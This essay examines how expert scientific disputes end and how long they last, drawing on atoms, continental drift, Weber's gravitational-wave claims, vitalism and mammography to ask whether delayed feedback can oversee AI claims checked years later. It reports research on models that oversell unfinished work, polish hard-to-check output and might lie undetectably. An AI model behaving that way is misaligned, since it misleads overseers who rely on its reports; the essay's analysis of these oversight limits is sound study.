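# Do Expert Disputes Resolve Over Time, and What That Means for Overseeing AI Claims That Are Checked Years Later

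## What does it mean for an expert dispute to be resolved?

An expert dispute is a disagreement among qualified people about a question that each side thinks has an answer. Historians of science have long studied how such disputes end. The subject now matters in practice because, under some proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI), somebody records an AI system's claim that nobody can check today. Once the answer is known, the developer rewards or corrects the system that made the claim. This works only if disputes end while the answer is still useful.

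An AI model might report that a certain training method will keep its successors honest. Existing work already comes close to this. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described an experiment in which Claude worked as an alignment researcher, looking for ways to make other models behave as their developers intend. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model with it, read the scores and tried again. On deception, its methods closed on average 85% of the gap between the small model's starting score and a perfect one. In another test, a weaker Claude model worked on an early version of a stronger one. Within 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The company writes that it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

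Part of the imagined report can be checked now. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the full account of the experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner defined deception as "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". They tried the best methods on a benchmark Claude had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had worked on, and the gains held up. They did not test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks, but a few months of work could probably answer that. The claim about successors is harder to check because the successors do not exist yet. If somebody catches a successor in a lie within three years, the claim was false. If nobody does, the successor is either honest or good at lying, and the record looks the same in both cases.

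### Training on judgements

A language model begins as a program that continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a model at this stage an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It fills in George W. Bush, then continues with text about plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Developers turn such a model into an assistant in three steps. They first train it on examples of questions with good answers. Then they collect people's choices between alternative answers and train a second model, the reward model, to give any text a single score based on those preferences. In the last step, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check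 of whether the answer matches the correct one or the code passes its tests can replace the reward model.

The overseer is the person, institution or AI system that judges the output and rewards, corrects or rejects it. Training pushes the model towards what the overseer rewards, which is only roughly what the overseer wants; Lambert calls the reward signal a proxy at best. The difference matters most where checking is hard. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell unfinished work, and whose output on hard-to-check tasks improves faster in appearance than in quality. The essay attributes this mainly to how developers grade such tasks in training. Its evidence is one researcher's experience with a few models, without measurements, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how training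 could have this effect: if it rewards human approval, the errors that remain will be mostly the ones that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Scalable oversight tries to improve judgements at the time they are made, by helping an overseer judge work that it could not have done or fully checked itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe the usual setup as a trusted but weaker judge facing a stronger, untrusted model. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares where several methods place the burden of judging. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments instead of the task. Recursive reward modelling delegates parts of the judgement to other trained models, which ultimately depend on human judgement. A third approach rewards each step of the reasoning, and works best where individual steps can be checked, as in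 mathematics.

The evidence for all this is still thin. Recchia and colleagues tested two very simple forms of assistance on people without expert knowledge and found no overall advantage. In one of their studies, participants who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

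Delayed feedback takes another route. It is information on whether an output was right that arrives long after the output, and its appeal is that the overseer need not be cleverer than the model, only later. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, built a working case. They gave a language model news up to a certain date and asked for the probability *p* that some event would happen afterwards. A separate model with access to later news established the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The reward was

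*y* · log(*p*) + (1 − *y*) · log(1 − *p*).

With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 scores about −0.1 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't. An overconfident model will score worse over many questions. After training on 5,120 such questions, the model's Brier score (the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) fell from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, so the model did barely better than that before training.

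Turtel and colleagues used events that were already over and hid the later news from the forecaster, so nobody had to wait for the outcomes. This is sensible, but it needs a large stock of questions that have already resolved, and no such stock exists for claims about the honesty of future models. Recording the claims is the easier part. Chen and colleagues had Claude write up each method before training and froze the text before any result came in, so that nobody could adjust the claim afterwards.

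### Five fates of a dispute

What the overseer finds on returning to a recorded claim depends on what has become of the dispute around it.

A dispute may end in a settled verdict, an answer that nearly all qualified people accept and build on without further argument. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a recent case. Most mathematicians expected it to be true, though a few, including J. E. Littlewood, did not. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

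An accepted verdict can also be overturned later, which is a reversal. In the 1910s and 1920s, cell biologists disagreed about how many chromosomes a human cell has. They came to accept Theophilus Painter's count of 48, and textbooks repeated it for about thirty years. In 1956, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used better preparations and counted 46.

A dispute can also end when people abandon the concept in which they framed it, and neither side turns out to have been right. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium, the luminiferous ether, and disagreed about whether the moving Earth drags it along. Bowkis and colleagues credit Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity with forcing physicists to give up the ether. An overseer who had recorded a claim about ether drag in 1880 could have marked both sides wrong in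 1920, but would have learned little about which side had reasoned better.

A dispute is dormant when people have stopped arguing about it without reaching an answer, and it may later revive. In 1866 the Linguistic Society of Paris wrote into its statutes that it would accept no papers on the origin of language. Linguists largely left the subject alone for about a century, and then some of them took it up again.

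Many disputes are still open, including whether present AI systems are well aligned, in the sense of really trying to do what they are supposed to do. Redwood Research reports that many people, especially AI company employees, think they are, but it disagrees.

### Agreement, truth and the end of argument

Calling a dispute resolved can mean that the experts agree, that the answer is true, or that the argument has stopped, and these do not always occur together. Biologists agreed on 48 chromosomes and had stopped arguing, but they were wrong. The linguists of Paris stopped arguing without agreeing on anything. The Riemann hypothesis was true throughout the 167 years in which nobody could prove it. The definition of a settled verdict used here does not require the verdict to be true, because otherwise any dispute whose verdict was later reversed would count as never having been settled.

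In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, O'Neil (2012) argued that agreement matters even in mathematics, where one might expect it to matter least. Shinichi Mochizuki had claimed a proof of the conjecture, which concerns whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. O'Neil considers proof social, because an argument counts as a proof only if its author can readily convince other mathematicians, and convincing them is the author's job. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis partly challenges this view. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that independent machine checks finished without errors on 21 November. The next day, Rubinstein's own guide for human readers was a 265-page working draft, with thirteen of the needed statements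 still unproved in ordinary terms. Experts therefore had good reason to accept the result well before they could explain it.

O'Neil's point still holds, but more narrowly. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but people have to agree that the statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities put this match in meaning first among their four criteria and relied on experts in Lean and in number theory to vet it.

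The distinction between truth and expert agreement matters to an overseer because, outside mathematics and events that anyone can look up, it mostly cannot observe truth. It can observe that experts agree or have stopped debating, and will have to reward a model on that basis. If a model had somehow reported in 1925 that humans have 46 chromosomes, which is the correct number, overseers would have corrected it towards 48 for three decades. Whether experts come to agree because of evidence or because one side retires therefore affects what a model would learn from their verdict.

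### Finding an answer and checking one

The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years, but checking the proof took a day. Besides vetting the statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities had to confirm that the code compiles, that it proves the intended statement, and that several separately written proof checkers accept it. Dozens of people did the first check, and the communities used two independent tools for the second. These checks are mechanical, and many people can do them at once. Scalable oversight also requires checking an answer to be easier than producing one, according to a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre.

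By contrast, the claim about honest successors could take much longer to check than to produce. The weaker Claude model needed 60 hours and about fifty attempts to find a training method for the stronger one. Checking that such a method keeps later models honest would require building and observing those models, which might take years. Redwood Research expects misleading output to persist longest on roughly this sort of task, where experts often disagree and checking may not be much easier than doing the work.

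The recorded length of a past dispute includes the time people spent looking for the decisive argument or experiment, the time they needed to check it, and the time it took to persuade the others. AI systems that search faster shorten the first of these, but they may do little for the rest, particularly where checking means following patients for ten years. If nearly all of a century-long dispute was spent searching, its length is a poor guide to how long similar disputes will last with AI, but it is a fairly good guide if the time was spent waiting for observations.

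### Three conditions

Delayed feedback can work only if a verdict comes in time to be used and the question still makes sense by then.

Turtel and colleagues met all three conditions by how they built their questions. Each was a yes-or-no question about politics, economics or companies, concerned an event that was bound to resolve within days to several weeks, and used wording that kept its meaning throughout. The team discarded any question that the second model could not resolve with high confidence. This is good practice for training a forecaster, but it removes exactly the cases that resemble an unsettled expert dispute, so the improvement in forecasting is not evidence about those cases.

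The claim about honest successors may fail on every count. A verdict may never come, since an undetected lie leaves no trace. Hard-to-check tasks differ a good deal in whether the truth ever comes out. Open and dormant disputes also leave the overseer with no verdict to base a reward on. A reversal is worse in one respect, because by then the overseer has rewarded the wrong answer and may have trained further models on it.

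Disputes about whether an AI system is safe may need to be resolved quickly. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps to estimate whether the next one is safe, and the next one, once deployed, helps to assess its own successor. Each dispute would have to be settled before deployment, but much of the best evidence, how the system behaves when the stakes are real, is only available afterwards. Other sciences can tolerate late corrections because a mistaken paper can stand for a decade without disaster. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot count on this, since an overconfident assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. They accept that tests on today's weaker models are reliable and carry little risk, but doubt that the methods will work on systems beyond human level. Redwood Research's *How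 do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* reaches the related conclusion that AI systems that take over the work of aligning their successors would need good judgement even where feedback is poor or missing.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. The definition of deception in the experiment with Claude assumes that a model privately knows things its statements can contradict. That seems reasonable for now, but researchers might later decide that the definition combines several different things or doesn't fit how newer models work. Bowkis and colleagues also expect safety assessments written by AI to move towards concepts unfamiliar to people. A claim recorded today that a method "keeps successors honest" could then depend on a concept researchers no longer use, as claims about ether drag do.

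## In what ways do disputes end?

An overseer who finds that experts have stopped arguing needs to know why they stopped. Between 1978 and 1982, more than thirty scholars studied this question in an American research project, and Engelhardt and Caplan (1987) edited the resulting book, *Scientific Controversies*. Its main cases were public disputes about the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, the classification of homosexuality as a disease, workplace safety standards, and nuclear power.

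### Kinds of closure

The philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished three ways that disputes end, which *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* (Vallverdú, 2005) describes alongside later schemes. Resolution means that evidence and reasoning decided the matter. Closure, in McMullin's narrow sense, means that something else did, often a new law or a court ruling. Abandonment means that the participants forgot the matter or died. This leaves the dispute dormant, which is different from people dropping the concept itself. The nearest label for that is Wiebe Bijker's "redefinition of the problem", where people conclude that they had posed the question badly.

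Tom Beauchamp, another contributor, identified five ways disputes end. In closure by sound argument, one side has the better case by the standards of evidence and the others come to see it. In closure by consensus, people agree that the results are good enough to stop, though nobody has produced a decisive argument. In procedural closure, people follow steps set beforehand, such as a vote or an expert panel. In closure by negotiation, the parties strike a deal that suits them. In natural death, researchers move on to newer problems. Beauchamp notes in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) that the ordinary word "closure" also covers disputes that end without reaching the truth.

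Only a sound argument is by definition evidence about the truth, but this is of limited help to an overseer because the winners of nearly every dispute believe their argument was sound. Consensus is informative to the extent that people reached it independently. In 1969 the US Food and Drug Administration banned the sweetener cyclamate over bladder tumours in rats. Vallverdú reports that Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow within 72 hours, without doing their own tests, and that the decisive experiment had used a ten-to-one mixture of cyclamate and saccharin. An overseer who treated each country's decision as independent evidence would have counted the same flawed experiment several times.

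When a formal procedure ends a dispute, the result is only as informative as the evidence or opinions that went into it. In 1974 the American Psychiatric Association held a referendum on its decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder, and the result showed only how its members voted. Markle and Chubin (1987), in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, examined a US National Institutes of Health consensus conference on liver transplants and concluded that such meetings contain controversies rather than resolve them. Negotiated endings mostly reflect the parties' interests and bargaining power. When a dispute dies a natural death because people stop pursuing it, we learn nothing about who was right.

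### Atoms

Late nineteenth-century chemists worked with atoms every day, but Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the most eminent of them, and the physicist Ernst Mach considered atoms a convenient fiction. The evidence that changed this began with an observation by the botanist Robert Brown in 1827. *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"* (Duplantier, 2007) describes how Brown saw granules from pollen jiggling endlessly in water and at first took them for the elementary particles of living matter. But grains of powdered window glass, granite and a fragment of the Sphinx moved too. Brown also shook grainy water with almond oil until some droplets held a single grain. These grains kept moving, even though the oil had almost stopped evaporation and there were no other grains to attract them.

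From the 1860s, several people suggested that molecules of the liquid were knocking the grains about. The cytologist Karl von Nägeli objected that a single blow would have no visible effect, because a grain weighs hundreds of millions of times as much as a molecule, and that blows from all sides would cancel out. In 1906 Marian von Smoluchowski answered by comparing the blows to coin tosses. Wins and losses are equal on average, but after *n* tosses they typically differ by about √(2*n*/π), which is 80 after 10,000 tosses. A grain in a liquid is hit about 10²⁰ times a second, and the imbalances add up to a motion visible under a microscope.

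Albert Einstein had reached the same result in 1905 by another route. According to *Viscosity from Newton to Modern Non-equilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, he opened by contrasting what thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of heat predicted. If thermodynamics held exactly, a grain in a still liquid of even temperature should not keep moving by itself. If heat is the motion of molecules, the grain must wander for ever, and its average squared displacement in one direction after time *t* is

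⟨*x*²⟩ = *RTt* / (3π*ηaN*).

Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *η* the liquid's viscosity, *a* the grain's radius and *N* Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in about two grams of hydrogen. An experimenter can measure everything in the formula except *N*, and so can calculate *N* from how far a grain drifts. A grain one micrometre across, in water at 17 °C, drifts a little under a micrometre in a second but only about seven micrometres in a minute, because the distance grows with the square root of the time.

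This also explained why earlier measurements of the grains' speed had seemed to refute kinetic theory. The theory gave 0.4 centimetres a second for a typical grain, while Felix Exner's tracings gave about 0.0003. The experimenters had been measuring the wrong quantity, because a grain changes direction so often that an observer sees only its net shift between two observations, and its apparent speed depends on the time between them.

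From 1908, Jean Perrin calculated Avogadro's number, *N*, from how suspended grains spread out by height, how far they moved and how much they rotated. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* of 1926 lists his results as 6.82, 6.88 and 6.5 × 10²³. By 1913 he could list thirteen methods, some based on unrelated phenomena such as radioactivity and the blue of the sky, and all gave values between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³. *100 years of Einstein's theory of Brownian motion* credits this agreement, more than any single experiment, with ending the opposition to atoms. Wilhelm Ostwald had conceded by 1909. Ernst Mach and the physicist Pierre Duhem never accepted atoms, so even this textbook case of a sound argument did not persuade everyone.

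### Continental drift

In January 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to the matching coasts of Africa and South America, to fossils of the same land animals and plants on both sides of the Atlantic, and to the marks of ancient ice sheets in places that are now hot. Most opponents held that the continents had never moved, and explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk.

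Wegener also offered a direct test. Repeated measurements of longitude should show Greenland moving west by more than ten metres a year. Early surveys seemed to support him, but their errors were larger than the effect, and the true rate is around two centimetres a year. In the 1920s the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys correctly calculated that the forces Wegener had suggested were far too weak to push continents through the ocean floor. By 1930 most American geologists and many Europeans had rejected drift. The *Preface* (1987) to Engelhardt and Caplan's volume maintains that even this dispute was shaped by more than the pursuit of knowledge. Attachment to the older picture probably did prolong it, but Wegener's opponents also had a decent case.

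Evidence from the sea floor ended the argument over whether continents move. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews combined the idea that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards with the idea that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. If both were true, the rock on either side of a ridge should carry magnetic stripes in a mirror-image pattern, with widths that fit the dates of the reversals. Anyone who thought the ocean floor was old and fixed had no reason to expect the symmetry or the matching widths. In 1966 Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published a ship's magnetic record from a ridge in the South Pacific. The pattern was almost perfectly symmetrical, and the widths fitted a timetable of reversals that other researchers had worked out from lava on land. By about 1968 nearly all geologists accepted that continents move as parts of larger plates,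 though Jeffreys rejected the idea until his death in 1989.

### Weber's waves and the experimenters' regress

Einstein's theory of gravity predicts gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland tried to detect them with aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, which should ring very slightly when a wave passes. In 1969 he reported that two cylinders about 1,000 kilometres apart had repeatedly rung at the same moment. If he was right, other groups with similar cylinders would find such coincidences too. Sceptics expected them to find none, because waves that strong implied that our galaxy was losing mass faster than astronomers could believe.

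By 1975 groups in the United States, the Soviet Union and western Europe had looked for Weber's signals and found none. Critics had also found an error in one of his computer programs. Worse, Weber had reported that his detector and one in Rochester, New York, recorded signals at the same time, but the clocks used for the two sets of records turned out to be more than four hours apart. Almost everyone except Weber then gave up on his claim.

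The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the scientists during the dispute and saw in it a general problem, which he called the experimenters' regress. Scientists need a good detector to find out whether strong gravitational waves exist, but to find out whether a detector is good, they must see whether it gives the right result, which depends on whether strong waves exist. A group that saw nothing could say that Weber was wrong, and Weber could reply that the group's detector was poor. The critics tried to break this circle by feeding their bars artificial pulses of known energy, which their method of analysis picked up better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might not resemble the pulses.

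Collins concluded that no rule of method had forced the outcome. Martin and Richards (1995), in *Scientific Knowledge, Controversy, and Public Decision-Making*, describe the school of research that followed. It attributes the end of a dispute to "the pressures and constraints exerted by the adjudicating community" rather than to rigorous testing. They apply the idea to Linus Pauling's claim that very large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. Two trials at the Mayo Clinic, in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. Pauling's side disputed the trials' design, so here too people judged the test partly by whether they believed its result.

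The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that Weber's critics had good reasons that were not circular. Several of them had run Weber's own preferred analysis on their data and still found nothing. A programming error or a four-hour gap between clocks is a fault whether or not gravitational waves exist. Franklin's argument seems stronger. The regress is a real difficulty when there is only one kind of instrument and it can be checked only by its results, but that was only partly true of Weber's bars.

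A dispute can also end when different methods give nearly the same answer, as happened with the dispute over atoms. Nobody knew Avogadro's number beforehand, so a sceptic could have doubted any one of Perrin's methods, but it is much harder to explain why thirteen faulty methods would all be wrong by nearly the same amount. The less independent the methods are, the weaker this argument is. Perrin's three results from suspended grains were all 8 to 14% above the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³, which suggests that they shared some source of error. Their agreement was good evidence that molecules exist, but weaker evidence for the exact number.

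In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens accepts much of what Collins says about individual scientists, including that they weigh evidence differently and that their ambitions and tastes affect how they do so. Strevens holds that science works anyway because it obliges them to argue in public only with empirical tests, ideally ones whose outcome one theory can explain and its rival cannot. Opinions may differ for decades, but these tests accumulate until one side can no longer explain the results. Continental drift fits this account well, since geologists who disliked the idea still had to address the magnetic stripes on the seafloor. But nothing in the account guarantees that disputes end quickly, which matters a great deal to an overseer. The dispute over whether science is a social process or a path to truth has itself mostly died down, and *The Quiet Resolution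 of the Science Wars* finds few people left at either extreme.

Social pressure can also discourage further tests. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a tabletop apparatus. Many laboratories tried to repeat this and failed, which was strong evidence against the claim. *Gatekeeping* (2026) argues that mockery then helped settle the dispute and made it very hard for anybody to reopen it. Cold fusion may well be unreal, as most physicists think. But if researchers who looked again risked their reputations, the long silence afterwards adds little to the case against it.

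### Vitalism

Vitalists held that living things depend on a force or principle that lifeless matter lacks, while mechanists held that physics and chemistry would be enough to explain life. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, outside a living body. Vitalists could still locate the vital force elsewhere, for instance in the way a body organises itself, although textbooks long presented Wöhler's result as the refutation of vitalism.

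Fermentation looked like a better test. Scientific American's *What Happens When an Entire Generation of Scientists Changes Its Mind* recounts how Louis Pasteur argued in 1860 that microorganisms cause it, against the prevailing view that it was a spontaneous chemical reaction. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground up yeast, pressed out the juice and found that the cell-free juice turned sugar into alcohol. But the vitalists had gained a result in their favor in 1891, when Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a newly divided sea-urchin egg. If the embryo worked like a machine, each cell should have grown into half a larva, but each could grow into a small whole one. Driesch came to believe that a non-physical agency he called entelechy guided development.

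Mechanists could not explain Driesch's larvae, but they expected that somebody would. Neither side's prediction included a date or a measurable quantity, so no measurement like Perrin's could settle the dispute. Over the next sixty years biologists worked out how enzymes and genes operate, and the general question gradually dropped out of research. Most biologists today would call vitalism false. Yet the mechanists of 1891 had not imagined a machine that carries a full set of instructions in every cell, which is roughly why half an embryo can make a whole animal. The dispute was therefore partly settled and partly abandoned.

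### Disputes that outlast the evidence

When a dispute is also about what people should do, both sides can accept the same numbers and still disagree. Scientific American follows one such dispute across five decades, over whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms. In 1989 American medical bodies recommended screening from age 40. In 1992 a large Canadian trial found that screening did not reduce deaths in this age group, and the National Cancer Institute withdrew its support. A 1997 conference concluded that the data did not justify routine screening, but after senators voted 98–0 in favour of it, the institute restored its support. In 2009 an expert panel, the US Preventive Services Task Force, advised against routine screening because doctors would have to screen almost 2,000 women to save one life. In 2024 the panel recommended it.

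According to the magazine, the data had changed little throughout. That is slightly too strong, because the task force also cited a rise in breast cancer among younger women. But the trials had long shown a large benefit for a few women and smaller harms for many, and no trial can determine how to weigh the benefit against the harms.

Brian Martin, writing in The Conversation, gives other reasons why evidence rarely ends these disputes. Each side puts the burden of proof on its opponents. Supporters of fluoride in drinking water want convincing evidence of harm before they reconsider, while critics want proof beyond reasonable doubt that it is safe. Campaigners mostly spend time with their own side. Companies with money at stake can pay to keep a question open, as the tobacco industry did over smoking and cancer. Sometimes people care about a different question from the stated one. *Scientific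 Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the fight over genetically modified crops is mainly about political and economic control of farming. In the survey *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018), American climate experts agreed more strongly than American non-experts that disputes about climate change are mostly about policy rather than core science.

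An overseer can sometimes separate the factual claim in a dispute from the recommendation. Evidence can correct the claim that screening 2,000 women in their forties prevents about one death. But an overseer who checked "Women in their forties should have mammograms" against official advice would have judged it right, then wrong, then right again as the advice changed.

### What the overseer would have recorded

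For the four scientific disputes, an overseer who followed expert opinion would have made roughly these entries:

| Claim | Early entry | Later entry |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms exist | 1900: none, experts divided | From about 1910: correct |
| The continents have moved | 1930: incorrect, if judged by American geologists | From about 1968: correct |
| Weber's bars are detecting gravitational waves | 1970: none, too few checks | From about 1975: incorrect |
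| Life depends on a non-physical agency | 1900: none, experts divided | By about 1960: incorrect, or no longer a question |

The dispute over continental drift would have done the most damage. An overseer who treated the American majority view of 1930 as final would have trained a model away from the right answer for more than thirty years. A stricter overseer who waited for nearly all qualified people to agree would have left the entry blank, because drift still had defenders in South Africa and Europe, but would have had to wait 56 years from Wegener's first lecture to fill it in.

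The wording of the entry matters almost as much as its date. Wegener claimed that the continents had moved, that they ploughed through the ocean floor, and that Greenland was moving at more than ten metres a year. Only the first claim was right, and the last was wrong by a factor of several hundred. If the overseer had filed all three claims under "continental drift", a model that made them would have earned full credit in 1968. The LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves in September 2015, but they were far too weak for Weber's bars to have registered, so the entry against his earlier claim of a detection should stand.

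In the vitalism dispute, an overseer would have done better to check narrower claims. "Fermentation requires living cells" would have looked correct in 1870 and clearly wrong after 1897, while the general question stayed open for another half-century.

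## How long do disputes last, and how is that measured?

The dispute over continental drift lasted 56 years, and the one over Weber's bars lasted about six. Nobody knows which is more typical, because no published study appears to have followed a representative sample of disputes from beginning to end. Radicchi (2012), in *In science "there is no bad publicity"*, remarked that philosophers of science had studied controversies only through popular examples, never quantitatively. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*, still found little evidence on how much scientists disagree and what results. Researchers have estimated a half-life for medical conclusions and traced the collapse of research subfields, but neither measures how long people argued before they reached a verdict, so the evidence on that is indirect.

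### Computing a resolution rate

A proper study would start from a list of disputes compiled before their outcomes were known. For example, a researcher could take every disagreement mentioned in a field's 1990 review articles and record when and how each one ended. The settlement rate is the number of settled disputes divided by the total number of years that all the disputes were open. The abandonment rate is the number of abandoned disputes divided by the same total.

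In an invented example, the researcher follows 100 disputes for ten years. Thirty end in a settled verdict, 15 are abandoned and 55 are still open. The 45 that ended were open for a total of about 203 years and the other 55 for 550 years, which adds up to about 753 dispute-years. Dividing by that total gives a rate of about 4% a year for settled verdicts and 2% a year for abandonments.

If the settlement rate *s* and the abandonment rate *a* stay constant, the share of disputes still open after *t* years is

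e^(−(*s* + *a*)*t*),

and the share with a settled verdict is

*s* / (*s* + *a*) · (1 − e^(−(*s* + *a*)*t*)).

With rates of 4% and 2%, this gives:

| Years since the start | Settled | Abandoned | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| 10 | 30% | 15% | 55% |
| 20 | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| 50 | 63% | 32% | 5% |

Two thirds of the disputes are eventually settled, and the rest are abandoned. The disputes have a half-life of 11.6 years, meaning that half are settled or abandoned within that time. An overseer who needed verdicts within three years would get them for about one claim in nine.

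Statisticians call the 55 open disputes censored, because the researcher knows that each lasts more than ten years but not how much more. The true average length in this example is 16.7 years. Leaving out the open disputes and averaging the 45 whose length is known gives 4.5 years, which is too low by a factor of nearly four. The rate takes the open disputes into account by counting the years they have lasted so far.

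Abandonment needs separate treatment because once people have dropped the concept, the original question will never get a verdict. Treating abandoned disputes like the censored ones, as if they could still be settled later, would raise the ten-year estimate only slightly, from 30% to 33%, but it would also predict that every dispute is settled eventually. An overseer who relied on that prediction would wait forever for a third of the verdicts. Dormant disputes should count as open because they can revive, though it may be hard to tell them from abandoned ones while nobody is discussing either.

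The assumption of constant rates is the weakest part of the example, because easier questions leave the sample first. If half of all disputes are settled at a rate of 20% a year and half at 1%, and none are abandoned, about a tenth end in the first year. After ten years, 87% of those still open are of the slow kind, and the overall rate has fallen to about 3.5% a year. A question that experts have already argued over for thirty years will therefore probably take longer to settle than the average new question.

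### Which disputes get counted

Radicchi's opening examples include the theories of Copernicus, Darwin and Wegener, which prevailed, and N-rays, cold fusion and the memory of water, which did not. Most people who write about scientific disputes use a similar list of famous cases, nearly all of which have a clear winner. Such a sample will overstate how often disputes are settled, because hardly anyone writes the history of a minor dispute that faded without a resolution.

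Radicchi measured part of this effect by looking at formal comments, short articles that criticise a paper in the journal that published it. Only 3% of papers in *Physical Review Letters* drew a comment, but the five most cited papers in that group were all among the journal's sixteen most cited. Disputes that leave a formal record therefore tend to concern unusually influential work. Radicchi could not tell whether important papers attract comments or comments attract citations. Comments have also become rarer, but scientists may not be disagreeing less, since writing a comment takes a lot of work, makes enemies and does little for a career.

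Sampling the disputes that are open today creates the opposite problem, because a long dispute is more likely than a short one to be open on any given date. In the example above, disputes last 16.7 years on average, but those open on a given date last an average of 33 years from start to finish. Judging a field by its well-known unsolved questions therefore makes it look slower to resolve disputes than it is.

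The measured length of a dispute also depends on which events count as its start and end. The dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer is about as clearly settled as any in medicine. Franz Müller, a physician in Cologne, reported in 1939 that men with lung cancer were far more often heavy smokers than healthy men were. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 male patients without it, and found two non-smokers in the first group and 27 in the second. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that an inherited trait might cause both the craving for tobacco and the cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied that if smokers have nine times the risk of lung cancer and smoking itself has no effect, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody knew of any such trait.

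Britain's Medical Research Council concluded in 1957 that smoking was a direct cause of lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General's report reached the same conclusion in 1964. Fisher died in 1962, still unconvinced. The dispute lasted seven years if it began with Doll and Hill in 1950 and ended with the Medical Research Council, and 25 years if it began with Müller in 1939 and ended with the Surgeon General. Both measurements are defensible, so a study of many disputes would have to choose one rule and apply it to all of them.

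### Divisions in a citation network

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010) tried to date the end of disputes using citations between papers, without relying on anyone's judgement of the science. They reasoned that a disputed literature splits into groups of papers that mostly cite others in the same group, and that this split becomes less pronounced as people come to agree.

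The method starts with a collection of papers on one question. A computer program sorts the papers into groups so that the share of citations that stay within a group is as far as possible above the share expected by chance. The difference between these two shares is called modularity. With two groups that have equal shares of the citations, chance alone would keep half of the citations within a group, so if 80% stay within a group, the modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If only half do, the modularity is zero and the grouping is no better than chance. In *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, adams and Light (2015) consider a literature to have reached consensus when its modularity has fallen to a low level and stays there.

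Shwed and Bearman tried this on conclusions that scientists now accept, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They studied six such cases, according to a project summary on Grantome, a website that lists research grants. In these cases, the divisions became less important as consensus formed. Shwed and Bearman then turned to two questions they classed as contested, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines are linked to autism.

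*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) also found that research literatures develop in different ways. It describes climate change research as a spiral, in which each answer quickly raises new questions in new areas. Smoking research in the 1950s was cyclical and kept returning to old questions. Work on autism and vaccines was flat, because the researchers were responding to outside criticism that Shwed and Bearman consider irrelevant to the science. An overseer could easily mistake the climate and vaccine literatures for unresolved disputes. Climate researchers publish many papers that disagree, but mostly about questions that arise only once earlier ones have been answered. Papers on autism and vaccines kept appearing although, on this account, scientists had little left to argue about.

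When the US Supreme Court heard a case on same-sex marriage in 2013, Justice Antonin Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex parents fare. adams and Light applied the citation test to this literature and found a consensus, dating from the early 2000s, that these children do no better or worse than others. If they are right, Scalia, a well-informed outsider, was about a decade behind the research. They add that a consensus can change and may be wrong.

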